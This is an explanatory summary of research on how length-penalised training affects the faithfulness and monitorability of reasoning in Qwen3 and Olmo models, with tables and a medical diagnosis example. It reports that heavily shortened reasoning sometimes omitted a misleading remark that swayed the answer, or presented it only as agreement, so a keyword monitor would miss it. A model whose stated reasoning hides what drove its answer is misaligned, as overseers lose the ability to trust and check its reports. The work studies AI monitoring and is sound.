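where the two values of $a$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the reasoning. For the original Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is about 30% of the possible improvement.

The researchers used three methods to train three models on competition mathematics. One method cut responses off at a fixed limit. Another rewarded correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. The third, which they tested with three target lengths, put the target in the prompt and penalised any difference from it. The table gives the faithfulness score as a percentage, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is how often a model's repeated answers to a question matched its most common answer.

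| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| Fixed limit | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Shorter than other responses | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

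Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained cases, but shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause. Among the three target lengths, the longest led to the lowest faithfulness score in two of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, rewarding responses for being shorter than others shortened the reasoning by 65%, yet faithfulness rose.

Changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, even a perfect observer can predict only 60% of its answers. The original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range, and for only 1% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those with slightly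 raised glucose and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

A low score can therefore mean that the reasoning left something out, or that the model followed its stated reasons less reliably. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasoning left things out. When the related question had a different answer from the original question, the reasoning became less useful to the observer in 10 of the 15 cases. They compared the trained models with the models before training, not with models given the same mathematics training without pressure on length, so the mathematics training may have caused some of the inconsistency.

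They also measured *monitorability*, meaning whether another model can tell from the reasoning alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. In a test where the prompt revealed the user's opinion, monitorability never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, which still left room to mention that opinion.

In the other test, a medical question included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With a target of 512 tokens, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop depended more on how much shorter the reasoning had become than on its final length. For example, Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a fixed limit, but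 Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

When the reasoning was heavily shortened, some of Qwen3-8B's responses no longer mentioned the remark, and the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that mentioned it only as agreeing with a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count those Qwen3-4B responses as faithful, although a reader wouldn't learn from them that the remark had influenced the answer.

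*Drop the Act* (2026) includes a score for reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. On programming problems, a penalty of 0.000025 per character produced the shortest reasoning of the methods compared but raised this score from 0.267 to 0.374. The penalty may have removed useful steps more readily than padding, since it applied equally to both. When an AI judge compared outputs for padding relative to their length, its verdicts were almost evenly split, with the penalised version at 51% against the baseline.

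All of these tests used fairly short tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a harder test with long, multi-step tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough for the researchers to measure monitorability.
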